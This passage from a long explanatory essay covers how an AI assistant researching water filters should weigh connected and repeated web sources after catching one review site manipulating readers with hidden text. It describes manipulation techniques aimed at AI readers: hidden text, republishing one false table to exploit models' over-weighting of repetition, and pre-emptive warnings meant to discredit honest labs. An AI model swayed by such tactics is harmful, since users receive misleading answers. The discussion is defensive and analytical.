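| 0.3 | 26% | 1% |
| 0.63 | 49% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 67% | 6% |
| 1 | 74% | 9% |

If A and B have the same base rate, the tie between them can never by itself make B more suspect than A. The alarm about A still leaves a wide range for how much distrust should pass to B, from none (0) to all (1). Choosing either end as a default would be a mistake, because passing on none ignores the shared owner and passing on all assumes that he treats all his sites alike.

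Because the rule multiplies by the tie strength, an assistant that is unsure of the tie strength can use the average. Suppose similar registration records make it 50% confident that A and B have the same owner. The tie strength is 0.63 if they do and 0 if they don't. The average is 0.315, which raises the assistant's distrust of B from 5% to 27%. This shortcut works if B's base rate is the same whether or not they share an owner, and if the alarm gives no evidence about who owns B.

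The average of 0.315 applies only until the assistant learns whether the second site is manipulative. If it confirms that both sites are, it should also become more confident that they have the same owner. Two unconnected sites would both be manipulative about 0.25% of the time, compared with 3.2% for two sites with a common owner. The probability of a common owner therefore rises from 50% to 93%, and the assistant should put the probability that a third site with similar registration records is manipulative above 0.315.

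When the assistant can't estimate even an average strength for the tie, it can try a low and a high value and see whether its answer to the user would change. The tie strength hardly matters if B only repeats what the laboratory has already established. If B is the only source for something important, examining B is usually more useful than refining the estimate of the tie. Running the detector on B takes a moment. If the owner manipulates by hidden text and the detector finds none, a tie strength of 0.63 would put distrust of B at 14% instead of 49%, and the whole range from no tie to a perfect one would fall from 5–74% to 1–33%. If the owner tends to plant false test results instead, the assistant would have to check B's figures.

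## What happens to a claim when its sources lose credit

The user asked which filter removes more lead, so the assistant has to use its new opinion of the sites to update its credence in the claim. Suppose four pages put X ahead: review site A, blog C, newspaper article E, and a new page by a hobbyist who ran his own test. Each page on its own would have a likelihood ratio of 3, and the user starts at even odds.

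| What the assistant assumes | Ratios multiplied | Odds for X | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four pages report separate tests | 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 | 81 to 1 | 0.99 |
| A, C and E all report A's test | 3 × 3 | 9 to 1 | 0.90 |
| A would have put X ahead whatever the truth | 1 × 3 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |

Recognising that three pages report the same test divides the odds by nine and requires no distrust of anyone. Learning that A's owner would have praised X anyway divides them by only another three. Most of the correction would therefore have been necessary even if A had been honest. The hobbyist's test by itself supports the final credence of 0.75.

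The assistant can do this by grouping the pages by where their evidence came from, giving each group one likelihood ratio, and moving that ratio towards 1 if the evidence came from a source that may be manipulative. When the assistant was 74% confident that A was manipulative, A's verdict had a ratio of 1.24. Combined with the hobbyist's ratio of 3, that gives odds of 3.7 to 1, or a credence of 0.79 in X. The report from laboratory G, with a ratio of 9, would then move the credence to 0.97 if it favoured X or 0.29 if it favoured Y. Either result would change the credence far more than setting A's ratio to 1 instead of 1.24.

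Blog C no longer counts as an independent source for the table, but its credit for honesty is unchanged. If the blogger also writes that X clogged after a month in his own kitchen, that report counts as much as before. If E's reporter paid for a separate test, E belongs in two groups, and the new test contributes its own factor of 3.

### What ten related pages are worth

Grouping works when pages share either all their evidence or none. Many pages share only some, such as ten reviewers who bought the same brand of test kit. Suppose that k pages each estimate the percentage of lead that X removes, that their errors are normally distributed with the same variance v, and that the errors of any two pages have correlation ρ. The average of the k figures then has an error variance of v[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k. The average of n independent figures would have a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal gives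 the effective number of sources:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) credits this result to Clemen and Winkler (1985). Ten pages with a correlation of 0.7 are worth about 1.4 independent pages (10/7.3).

| Correlation of errors | 3 pages | 10 pages | 100 pages | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
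| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The upper limit is 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.1, no number of pages can count for more than ten independent ones. For a yes-or-no claim, the assistant can approximate the combined effect by raising a single page's likelihood ratio to the power n, the equivalent number of independent pages. Ten pages with a ratio of 3 and a correlation of 0.7 then multiply the odds by about 4.5, while ten independent pages would multiply them by 59,049.

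The correlation ρ is different from tie strength, which measures how strongly manipulation by one site suggests manipulation by another. Blog C had a tie strength of only 0.02 with A, but on the copied table its correlation with A is 1. The formula works only if every pair of pages is equally correlated. In the example with four pages, three of the six pairs have a correlation of 1 and three have 0. Putting the average of 0.5 into the formula gives 1.6 sources, but the right answer is 2. The assistant should therefore still group the pages first and add up the groups.

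### Why a shared origin leaves something to learn

An assistant should not always count pages with one origin as a single page, as Bara (2026) shows in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*. The title refers to Sybil attacks, in which one participant poses as many. Bara calls a report an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information about the truth to the reports already received, whoever wrote it and however original its wording.

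Suppose the laboratory publishes its result only as a bar chart, and ten bloggers each read the figure off the chart by eye. Let σ² be the variance of the laboratory's own error and ν² the variance of each blogger's reading error. If the bloggers misread the chart independently, the average of m readings has an error variance of:

σ² + ν²/m

Averaging more readings shrinks only the second term. If both kinds of error have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, one blogger's figure is typically off by 2.8 points and the average of ten by 2.1. Adding more bloggers cannot bring the error below 2. If the ten bloggers each read a chart from a different laboratory, their average would typically be off by 0.9.

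Reading errors may be correlated, especially if the readers are copies of one language model. Bara had a small model read memos about a fictional company and work out its total revenue, which each memo implied but never stated. He then combined the estimates as if they were independent. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true revenue 94% of the time with one reading of a memo, but 26% of the time with 32 readings of the same memo. Intervals from a method that accounted for the shared memo did so between 85% and 94% of the time. When 16 readings came from 16 separate memos, both methods reached 93%.

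The model's reading errors had a correlation of about 0.72. By Bara's formulas, an unlimited number of its readings of one memo would be worth only about 1.2 readings, compared with 3 if the errors were independent. So if one model summarizes G's report for ten websites, the ten summaries are worth little more than one.

The right correction depends on facts that may not be visible in the reports. Suppose two pages agree and each is right 70% of the time. The credence should be 0.70 if one copied the other and 0.845 if they are independent. Bara proves that any rule that uses only the reports must be off by at least 0.07 in one of these cases. Similar wording is also a poor guide to whether reports share a source. A program grouped the model's reports by similarity of text. The number of groups changed by 1.4 on average when Bara changed the presentation, but by only 0.04 when he quadrupled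 the number of underlying memos. The assistant needs other evidence of copying, such as shared errors and dates.

### When repeating one test beats adding another

Most people assume that varied evidence supports a claim better than repetitive evidence, other things being equal. Philosophers call this the variety-of-evidence thesis. The result of Bovens and Hartmann that came up earlier, about repeated readings from one instrument, is an exception to it. In their model, where a source is reliable with probability r and a randomizer confirms with probability a, two confirmations have these likelihood ratios:

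- from one source that reports twice: 1 + r/[(1 − r)a²]
- from two independent sources: {1 + r/[(1 − r)a]}²

Two passes from one home test kit can be stronger evidence that filtered water is below the legal limit for lead than one pass from each of two kits. Suppose that only 20% of kits work, and that a broken kit shows a pass at random 20% of the time. Two passes from one kit then have a likelihood ratio of 7.25, which raises even odds to a probability of 0.88. One pass from each of two kits has a ratio of 5.06, which gives 0.84. The single kit provides stronger evidence because a broken kit would seldom show two passes in a row.

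Two reports from one source give a higher credence than one report from each of two sources only if r/(1 − r) is less than 1 − 2a. This can't happen when a is 0.5 or more, and a promoter confirms much more than half the time. With a = 0.9 and the same r, the credence is 0.57 with one source and 0.62 with two.

Claveau objected that real instruments often fail systematically rather than at random, and showed that the thesis holds again in that case. Suppose a broken kit is stuck on one answer, with a 20% chance that the answer is a pass. A second pass from the same kit then adds nothing, so the ratio stays at 2.25 and the credence at 0.69. One pass from each of two kits still gives a credence of 0.84. A review site that earns money from X is like a kit stuck on "pass". Further praise from its owner, on the same site or another, gives no reason to think he tests filters.

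Philosophers disagree about how general the exceptions to the variety-of-evidence thesis are. Claveau also found cases in which gradually making sources more independent weakens the support for a claim. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, replied that Claveau's measure of independence is inconsistent and that these cases disappear with a better one. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found that the thesis can fail however likely the sources are to be unreliable. Landes and Destercke (2025), in *On the value of varied evidence for imprecise probabilities*, found that it can fail even when probabilities are given as ranges instead of exact values. An assistant can use variety as a rule of thumb, but it should consider how a source would fail before deciding how much weight to give a second report from it.

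### Why coordination removes the force of agreement

Agreement between sources is evidence for a claim because people who are wrong independently seldom give the same wrong answer. *Coherence and Reliability in Judicial Reasoning* (Schubert and Olsson, 2013) examines how agreement affects trust in witnesses who are either all reliable or all unreliable. Three review sites with one owner could also be all reliable or all unreliable.

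Suppose that the three sites all name X as the best of seven filters. Reliable sites always name the best one. Before reading them, the assistant gives each filter a 1 in 7 chance of being the best, and thinks it 20% likely that the sites are reliable. What it should conclude depends on how unreliable sites choose:

| How unreliable sites choose | Likelihood ratio for "reliable" | Credence that the sites are reliable | Credence that X is best |
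|---|---|---|---|
| Each picks a filter at random | 49 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| All name one filter, picked at random | 1 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| All promote X whatever the truth | 1/7 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

Three reliable sites will all name X whenever X is best, which has a probability of 1/7. Three sites that pick separately at random will all name X with a probability of only (1/7)³, so this agreement is 49 times as likely if the sites are reliable. If the unreliable sites all follow one random choice, they will all name X with a probability of 1/7, the same as reliable sites, and three pages support X exactly as much as one would.

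The sites are equally likely to be unreliable together in all three rows. Their agreement loses its force when unreliable sites share a script, because they then agree as easily as reliable ones. If the script is to promote X, agreement on X is even evidence that the sites are unreliable.

Statements can also support one another without being identical. Schubert and Olsson describe three witnesses who testify that John was at the scene of a robbery, owned the right type of gun, and deposited a large sum soon afterwards. They measure the coherence of such statements by how many times more probable it is that all are true than it would be if the statements were unrelated. For three identical statements with a probability of 1/7, this is the same 49. They prove that when the witnesses are either all reliable or all unreliable, greater coherence always means a higher probability that they are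 reliable. The proof holds fixed how much the listener trusts the witnesses at the start and after any single report, and it assumes that unreliable witnesses haven't agreed on a story.

Olsson proved in 2005 that no measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two sets of statements is more likely to be true, even when the witnesses are independent. Agreement on a very specific claim is more striking, which is a reason to trust the witnesses, but the claim was also less probable to begin with, and either effect can outweigh the other. When witnesses make different statements and their reliability varies independently, greater coherence doesn't always indicate greater reliability either. So a polished set of reviews that fit together perfectly is good evidence only if the assistant has some reason to believe that nobody coordinated them.

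### How language models count repeated evidence

Shao and colleagues tested whether language models can combine dependent reports correctly. They invented 2,976 cases in which two sources each issued three reports on a yes-or-no question. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. Each source had its own view of the answer, which was right with probability a, and each of its reports differed from that view with probability e. They varied a and e to set the correlation between reports from the same source to 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1.

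The prompt gave the models all these numbers, so every case had an exactly correct answer. If j of a source's three reports say yes, the probability of those reports when the truth is yes is:

a(1 − e)ʲe³⁻ʲ + (1 − a)eʲ(1 − e)³⁻ʲ

Swapping a and 1 − a gives the probability when the truth is no. Dividing the probability when the truth is yes by this gives the source's likelihood ratio. At a correlation of 0.3, a is 0.749 and e is 0.199, so three reports of yes have a ratio of 2.9. Three independent reports would have a ratio of 6.4, and three copies of one report would have a ratio of 1.9. The second report therefore counts as 0.53 of an independent report and the third as 0.18, which makes 1.7 in total with the first. The formula for the effective number of sources gives 1.9, which is slightly too high here.

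Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability in nearly every case. The researchers then added a common instruction, to use only the earliest report from each source and count it once. They measured error as the average squared distance from the right probability:

| Model | Effect when one source's reports are independent | Effect when they are fully dependent |
|---|---|---|
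| Claude Opus 5.5 | Error rises by 0.044 | No change |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Error rises by 0.044 | No change |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Error rises by 0.030 | Error falls by 0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Error falls by 0.014 | No clear change |

Opus and Sol followed the instruction perfectly, which made them discard good evidence. An error of 0.044 means being off by about 0.21 in a typical case. Haiku had been giving too much weight to reports that agreed, so the instruction helped it when the reports were redundant. Luna had mostly been repeating the starting probability. It seldom followed the instruction, but its answers still improved somewhat. A gentler note that warned against both overcounting and undercounting did almost no harm to any of the four, though it helped Haiku much less than the instruction did when the reports were fully dependent.

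Web search results don't include a, e or the correlation. When Shao and colleagues withheld these numbers and described the dependence in words, Opus matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. Both had matched it in all 998 when given the numbers. The strongest models can evidently do the arithmetic, but they still need a good estimate of how dependent the pages are on one another.

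Older and smaller models can do much worse when pages conflict. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or product. The models generally favoured a government source over a newspaper, and a newspaper over a private person or a social media user. The researchers then set one government table against two identical tables from social media:

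- With the two tables under different usernames, all 13 models switched to the social media answer, and their preferences moved by 34 percentage points on average.
- With both tables under the same username, all 13 still switched, and the average movement was 30 points.
- With both usernames above a single table, the models kept preferring the government, and the movement was only 6 points.

The models responded far more to repeated text than to how many people made the claim. A manipulator could exploit this by publishing one false table several times. Telling the models to ignore simple repetition helped but usually didn't restore their original preferences. Fine-tuning one small model and prompting it to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%. These models had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so an assistant that reasons about its sources may be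 less vulnerable.

Repetition has little effect when nothing contradicts the repeated page. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) gave four small models between one and five documents containing the answer to a question about fictional events. Extra copies and paraphrases of one document barely changed the share of correct answers. Five documents from different genres, such as a news story and a blog post, raised it by 11 to 24 percentage points compared with a single document. This gain shows that variety helps a model find an answer, but all the documents supported the right answer, so the study didn't test whether variety helps a model judge if an answer is true. A manipulator who rewrote one false figure as a news story, a blog post and an encyclopedia entry might well get the same benefit.

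Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found less double counting. In one of their tests, models solved arithmetic problems after one or two messages had proposed an answer. A second message that agreed with the first influenced the models less than the first had, and an exact repeat influenced them very little. The models were right to discount the repeat, but a different message should be discounted only if it depends on the first, so they may undercount independent confirmation.

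In the same study, wrong answers persuaded models more easily when the models already found them plausible. This is a problem if a model similar to the assistant wrote the pages, because both models may make the same mistakes. Agreement between the pages and the assistant is then weak evidence, even if nobody coordinated it.

Kawada and Kellis also found that recognising a bad answer often doesn't stop a model from using it. On logic puzzles, twelve models adopted invalid solutions in 93% to 100% of trials, including solutions that the same models had rejected when asked to check them separately. Similarly, an assistant might say, when asked, that A, C and E all report the same test, but still answer the user as if there had been three tests.

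## When distrust by association is a mistake

An assistant that knows how to extend distrust from one source to a connected one can still make mistakes by relying on a meaningless connection or applying its rule with the wrong numbers. People make the same errors, and experimenters have measured some of them.

### Where the inference breaks down

A's manipulation is a reason to distrust another page only if it makes that page more likely to be manipulative. Suppose A and laboratory G use the same large hosting company, whose customers are no more likely to be manipulative than other website owners. The shared host is then no evidence that G is manipulative. It would be some evidence if the company were known for ignoring complaints.

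Even a strong tie can become irrelevant once the assistant has better evidence about the page itself. The alarm on A raised the probability that B is manipulative to 49% because the assistant believed one person owned both sites. Suppose it learns that he sold B two years ago and that the hidden text on A first appeared last month. It now has to judge B by the new owner, and the alarm on A is hardly any evidence about that person.

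Another mistake is to compare a page with the wrong group. Suppose that 1,000 pages quote A. Of these, 900 are review sites, 99 of them manipulative, and 100 are newspaper articles, one of them manipulative. Newspaper article E then has a 1% chance of being manipulative, not the 10% chance suggested by all 1,000 pages. Philosophers call the problem of choosing a group the reference class problem, and it has no general solution. A sensible rule is to use the narrowest group that still has enough members to give a reliable estimate. If E is the only local newspaper article that quoted A last month, the group of such articles is too small.

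The assistant can also count the same tie twice. Suppose it already knows that A and B have the same owner, and then learns that they share an advertising account. The shared account is strong evidence of a common owner, but the assistant already knew about the owner. The alarm on A multiplied the odds that B is manipulative by about 18, which raised the probability from 5% to 49%. Applying the same factor again for the advertising account would raise it to 95% with no new evidence about B.

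### How readily people generalise

People let an encounter affect their trust in strangers even when an experimenter has made it uninformative. In *Determinants of Trust*, Schwerter and Zimmermann (2019) had pairs of people in Bonn do a typing task that earned each pair €10. One member of the pair could split the money or keep it all. The second learned what their partner had done, and that exactly half of all such partners had shared. This second person then received €5 and could send any part of it to a stranger who had not done the typing task. The stranger got double the amount sent and could return any part of it.

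Everyone knew the overall rate of sharing, so a selfish partner was no evidence about strangers. Yet people whose partner had shared sent €2.49 on average, while those whose partner had kept the money sent €1.13. They also expected to get back €0.91 for each euro sent after a generous partner, compared with €0.60 after a selfish one. The result also held among the 84 of 95 people who could still state the rate of sharing at the end, so forgetting doesn't explain it. When a random device decided who got paid, the difference in the amount sent was €0.29, which could easily be chance.

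Outside the laboratory, people seldom know the overall rate, and when they don't, some generalisation is right. Vermue, Meleady and Seger (2019), in *Member-to-member generalisation in trust behaviour*, had 135 British students play ten rounds of a similar game, with a new partner each round. The first three partners returned a good share, the next two returned nothing and the last five were generous again. The amount students sent, out of 10 tokens, rose by about 0.5 per round while trust was building, fell by 0.8 per round around the two betrayals and rose by 0.3 per round afterwards.

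A Bayesian learner would also react more to the betrayals. If it started with no idea how often partners return money, its estimate would rise from 50% to 80% over the first three rounds, fall to 57% after the betrayals and recover to 75% by the end. The estimate would rise by 10 percentage points per round, then fall by 11, then rise by 4. The students' losses of trust were larger relative to their gains than the learner's, but Bayes' rule explains part of the asymmetry.

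Roberts, Levine and Risen ran 21 studies with nearly 12,000 people, according to McCombs School of Business' *For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust*. One bad encounter reduced people's trust in a different person about twice as much as one good encounter increased it. That ratio is correct rather than biased for someone who expects two strangers in three to be trustworthy, because a betrayal is then more surprising. If an assistant expects 5% of review sites to be manipulative, finding that one site is manipulative should change its estimate for similar sites 19 times as much as finding that one is clean. The assistant makes a mistake if it changes its estimates too much overall, not if it changes them unevenly.

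In the same research, people's trust in algorithms didn't fall even after an algorithm had kept all their money. Roberts says this is because people don't lump AI agents together. That may be the opposite mistake, since two copies of one program are much more alike than two rideshare drivers are.

A shared label seems to be enough to spread distrust. *Once bitten, twice shy* (Chou, Hsu and Myung, 2022) reports six studies in which people who had seen a betrayal became less willing to trust someone new, but only if the newcomer nominally belonged to the betrayer's group. The effect also appeared in decisions about real donations to charities. Two charities that share only a category may have different staff, accounts and auditors, so a scandal at one is often poor evidence about the other.

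### Dropping the group once individuals are known

People can also let go of a group impression quickly. In Pärnamets, Granwald and Olsson's *Building and Dismantling Trust* (2018), 74 people first played 60 rounds against members of two groups, one in blue shirts and the other in yellow. One group returned the money 75% of the time and the other 25%. Participants learned the difference, and trusted the more reliable group in 76% of rounds and the less reliable one in 45%.

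They then played 12 rounds with each of four new people, two from each group. One person from each group behaved like the rest of it and the other behaved like the opposite group. Each partner's own behaviour affected participants' trust far more than group membership did. Participants trusted the reliable partner from the good group 78% of the time and the reliable partner from the bad group 72% of the time. They trusted the unreliable partner from the good group 43% of the time and the one from the bad group 41% of the time.

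In the first round, before they had seen any of this behaviour, participants already trusted 66% of the partners from the bad group. Checking individuals in this way is worthwhile when a group's members differ from one another. Each round offered a choice between keeping 10 points and taking a gamble that returned 20 if the partner reciprocated. At a 25% chance, the gamble was worth only 5 points on average, but participants found out how a partner behaved only if they took it. If a quarter of the bad group's members always reciprocate and the others never do, one gamble loses 5 points on average compared with keeping the 10, but it has a 25% chance of finding a good partner, who is worth an extra 10 points in each of the 11 remaining rounds. The expected gain of 27.5 points easily justifies the risk. If instead every member reciprocates a quarter of the time, the test is a waste.

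Gershman and Cikara (2022), in *Structure learning principles of stereotype change*, give a formula for how far the group should still count after such a check:

estimate = b × (individual's observed record) + (1 − b) × (group average), where b = 1 / (1 + τ²/σ²)

Here σ is how much members of the group typically differ from one another, and τ is the typical error in the observation of the individual. Suppose an owner's sites get 60% of their facts right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and a check of B finds 90% right, with an error of 10 points. The group average and the check then count equally, so the best estimate for B is 75%. If the check's error were 5 points, the estimate would be 84%. If the check's error were still 10 points but the sites' standard deviation were 5, the estimate would be 66%.

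### When a deviant leaves the group

Gershman and Cikara mainly ask whether an odd individual belongs to the group at all, a question that comes before this formula. Psychologists have long noticed that people protect a stereotype by treating anyone who contradicts it as an exception. Gershman and Cikara attribute this to a rational attempt to work out who belongs together.

An observer starts with a preference for few groups. If n individuals are already in one group, the probability that the next one joins it is n/(n + α), and the probability that it starts a new group is α/(n + α). A larger α makes the observer more willing to create new groups. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to combine these probabilities with how well each possibility explains the newcomer's traits.

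In a simplified version for websites, suppose an owner has ten sites without hidden text and an eleventh with some. With α = 1, the odds before looking at the traits are 10 to 1 that the new site belongs with the others. An observer who began with no idea how common hidden text was would, after seeing ten clean sites, expect it on the next site of the same kind with a probability of 1/12. For a site of a different kind, the probability would be 1/2, six times as high. Finding hidden text therefore raises the probability that the eleventh site is a separate case from 9% to 38%. If the site also has a different author and a different design, and each difference has the same factor of six, the probability rises to 96%.

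The other sites' expected rate of hidden text rises from 8.3% to 15.4% if the site that hid text belongs with them, and stays at 8.3% if it is a separate case. The more that site differs from the others, the more likely it is to be a separate case, so averaging over both possibilities gives 12.7% when hidden text is the only difference and 8.6% when there are three differences.

Moderately odd individuals change a group's image the most. A slightly odd one belongs to the group but differs too little to have much effect, and a very odd one ends up outside the group. For a moderately odd one, the model often creates a subgroup, which remains part of the larger group and shifts its image somewhat. Spreading the same unusual behaviour over several members, rather than concentrating it in one, also changes the image more, because no member stands out enough to be excluded.

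In *Social Group Discovery, Structure, and Stereotype Updating*, Martinez, Krasner and colleagues (2025) tested the theory in seven experiments. In one, 284 people learned the opinions of eight fictional individuals on eight political issues. Seven nearly always agreed with each other, and the eighth disagreed with them on a share of issues that varied between participants. At 25% disagreement, participants treated the eighth as a subgroup, and from about 50% they began to see two groups. The theory also predicted that participants would become less sure about the group's opinions as the eighth individual disagreed more, then surer again once they had excluded that individual from the group, but confidence ratings followed this pattern in only two of the experiments. Ratings of how similar the other members were to each other fitted the prediction better, though the researchers thought of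 that measure only afterwards.

An assistant should treat a manipulative site as separate from its owner's other sites only if the differences between them bear on who is responsible for the manipulation. If someone hacked the eleventh site, the assistant should trust the owner's other sites as much as it did before. A different design or author's name is a much weaker reason, because an owner can invent both in minutes and would do so if he knew that it protected his other sites.

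### Distrusting a page for its opinion

Sharing an opinion with A differs from most other ties to A because the opinion is also what the user asked about. If the assistant distrusts pages because they favour X, as A does, it is selecting evidence by the conclusion it supports.

Suppose X is better, and three honest testers each have a 75% chance of finding this out. The assistant ignores every tester who favours X. In 42% of cases, all three favour X, and the assistant has no evidence left. In the other 58%, at least one tester mistakenly favours Y, and the assistant counts only the testers who made that mistake. Its credence that Y is better is then at least 0.75, so no result could persuade it that X is better.

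*Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (Nguyen, 2018) describes the related error of someone who chooses advisers for their belief in the Paleo diet and is then impressed that they all recommend it. This way of choosing them guaranteed that they would agree, even if each reached the view independently. Similarly, an assistant that has dropped every page favouring X learns nothing from the agreement of the rest.

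Distrust based on disagreement can also divide a community permanently. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) simulated groups of 2 to 20 scientists choosing between an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that is in fact better. Each scientist who thinks the new treatment is better tries it and shares the results honestly with everyone. The others use the old one, so they can learn about the new one only from their colleagues' results.

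The scientists trust a colleague's results less the more they disagree with him. If two scientists' credences in the new treatment differ by d, and the listener would have given a reported result a probability of p anyway, then:

credence that the result is real = 1 − min(1, m × d) × (1 − p)

The number m sets how fast trust falls with disagreement, d. The listener works out what she would believe if the result were real and what she would believe if it weren't, then averages the two, weighted by her credence that the result is real. Once m × d reaches 1, that credence is just p, and the report has no effect on her.

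When m was 0, every group eventually agreed, usually on the better treatment. Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, half the runs ended in lasting polarization, 40% in agreement on the better treatment and 10% in agreement on the worse one, though these shares depend on the settings chosen. In one example, two scientists start with confidence levels of 0.6 and 0.3 in the better treatment. A good result moves them to 0.88 and 0.45. Both move in the right direction, but the gap between them grows from 0.3 to 0.43, so the sceptic will trust the next result less.

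Polarization was permanent only if some scientists came to ignore others completely. With m = 1, they always influenced each other a little, and every group reached agreement, though it took two or three times as long as with full trust. When scientists instead treated a distrusted colleague's results as evidence for the opposite conclusion, polarization became slightly more common and more of them ended up with the wrong belief.

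This is a strong argument against setting trust to zero because of an opinion, but a weak one against distrust in general, because everyone in the model is honest. O'Connor and Weatherall acknowledge this limitation and cite a similar model with one biased scientist, in which the others did better if they could discount his evidence. They suggest distrusting sources whose evidence persistently differs from most others'. For this to work on the web, the assistant would have to count independent sources rather than pages, because copied pages can easily outnumber the rest.

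Honest reasoners' beliefs can diverge even without a crude rule like this one. Earlier work reviewed in *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) suggests that this can happen when they are unsure about something besides the question in dispute. The honesty of a source could be one such uncertainty.

Language models have the same tendency to trust those who agree with them. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) asked a model for its opinion on a mild topic and how likely another speaker's judgment was to be sound. They asked about the speaker again after he had strongly agreed or disagreed with the model. Their theory predicts that trust rises after agreement and falls after disagreement, and the model's trust moved as predicted in 86% of 712 measurements. In simulated populations, agents that learn by this rule split into two hostile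 camps even without any bias for or against a group.

### Sources that teach distrust

Nguyen distinguishes an epistemic bubble, in which people don't hear other voices, from an echo chamber, in which they have learned to distrust those voices. New information can burst a bubble, but it may only strengthen the beliefs of people in an echo chamber. Their leaders have warned them that outsiders will disagree, so when outsiders do, the leaders seem to have been right. Nguyen takes this mechanism from the philosopher Endre Begby, who calls it evidential pre-emption.

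Page A could use the same trick on an assistant by warning that laboratories paid by Y's maker will claim that Y is better. Suppose the assistant initially thinks there is a 1% chance that Y's maker is paying G, and G then favours Y. A paid laboratory would certainly favour Y, and an honest one would favour it half the time if the two filters initially seemed equally likely to be better. The probability that G is paid therefore only doubles to 2%, and the credence in Y still rises to 0.89. If the assistant had believed A's warning and started at 50%, the probability that G is paid would rise to 67%, and the credence in Y would rise only to 0.63. The trick depends almost entirely on the assistant's earlier trust in A, so it fails once the assistant has caught A cheating.

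### Can sound statistics be unfair?

Some philosophers argue that judging people by their group can wrong them even when the statistics are correct. Tamar Gendler's *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011) discusses a dinner that the black historian John Hope Franklin hosted at a Washington club with few black members. That evening, a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to bring her coat. Gendler argues that anyone who absorbs the statistics of an unequal society will be prone to such assumptions. To treat people fairly, they must either ignore relevant information or work to resist what it suggests.

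Rima Basu goes further in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019). She considers someone who infers from a diner's race, on good statistical grounds, that he will tip badly. She thinks the belief can wrong the diner even if nobody acts on it, because we owe other people some care in what we believe about them. Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes a wrong closer to the assistant's work, testimonial injustice, which a listener commits by giving a speaker too little credibility because of a prejudice about the speaker's identity. Fricker's account requires prejudice, so an honest mistake about someone's credibility doesn't count.

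Evidentialists reply that only evidence should determine what we believe, and they can still explain what went wrong at the club. The attendants wore uniforms and Franklin did not, so the woman ignored better evidence about him. Even without that clue, statistics about the club would have justified only high confidence that he worked there, not outright belief. Georgi Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018), argues that racist beliefs of this kind fail by ordinary standards of evidence. Basu's diner is a harder case because the waiter is assumed to have reasoned correctly. The evidentialist then has to say that the wrong lies in how the waiter treats the diner, or in the injustice that produced the statistics.

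Distrusting a website by association can wrong the people who write it. This objection doesn't protect B while A's owner still runs it, because he is being judged by his own conduct. It is stronger for the blogger behind C, who would lose readers because of what a stranger did. It is strongest when a tie is a proxy for membership in a social group. Honest writers in poor countries may be more likely to use free hosting or to write imperfect English, and an assistant that distrusts these features would mostly be distrusting those writers. A widely used assistant would also repeat the judgment in millions of conversations, and the writers would probably never learn of it or get a chance to answer.

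An assistant can often be fair to a site with little loss of accuracy. If 4% of sites on free hosting are manipulative and 3% of others are, an assistant that ignores the difference misestimates the risk by about one percentage point. If the figures were 40% and 3%, ignoring the difference would put users in real danger, and their interests count too. The fairest response would then be to look for better evidence about the particular site, which would also make the answer more accurate.

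### Wide distrust or separate judgment

One argument for wide distrust is that anyone can create websites faster than an assistant can investigate them, and dropping one review among twenty rarely matters. Trusting a bad review could leave someone drinking lead, which is worse than missing a good review. Another argument is that distrusting an owner's other sites gives him more to lose by cheating, but this deters only people who control the offending site. Distrusting C and E because of A's hidden text wouldn't deter anyone, since neither the blogger nor the reporter could have prevented it.

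Judging each source separately keeps the assistant from discarding irreplaceable documents, such as G's report. It also gives attackers less reason to smear a source by planting ties to a manipulative one. And it lets the assistant correct its mistakes. An assistant that never reads B can't discover the good record that would clear B, just as participants who didn't trust a partner couldn't learn about him.

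Caution is a reason to accept less risk, but it doesn't make a page more likely to be manipulative. If wrongly trusting a page is nine times as bad as wrongly ignoring it, the assistant should ignore any page with more than a 10% chance of being manipulative. By the earlier estimates, this rules out B at 49% and the maker's page F at 16%. It keeps C and the forum member on D who linked to A, both at 4%, and G at 1%. To exclude C as well, the assistant would have to consider wrongly trusting a page more than 24 times as bad as wrongly ignoring it. It would then have to exclude every ordinary review site, even those with no tie to A, because their base rate is 5%.

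## What the assistant should do with a distrusted source

The 10% limit is one case of a general rule. Let v be what the user gains if the assistant uses an honest page, and c what the user loses if it uses a manipulative one, both compared with leaving the page out. If p is the probability that the page is manipulative, the expected value of using it is:

(1 − p)v − pc

The expected value is positive if p is below v/(v + c), which is 0.1 when c is nine times v. For the water filters, suppose c is only four times v, because the user can still test the water and return a bad filter. The limit is then 0.2, and the expected value simplifies to (1 − 5p)v.

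Language models need a limit because they sometimes adopt an answer that they would reject if asked to check it. An ideal reasoner wouldn't need one, because it could read every page, give each the correct likelihood ratio, and lose nothing by reading a worthless one. Here, c is the harm that a manipulative page does by influencing the answer more than it should, so an assistant that weighs evidence well can use a higher limit.

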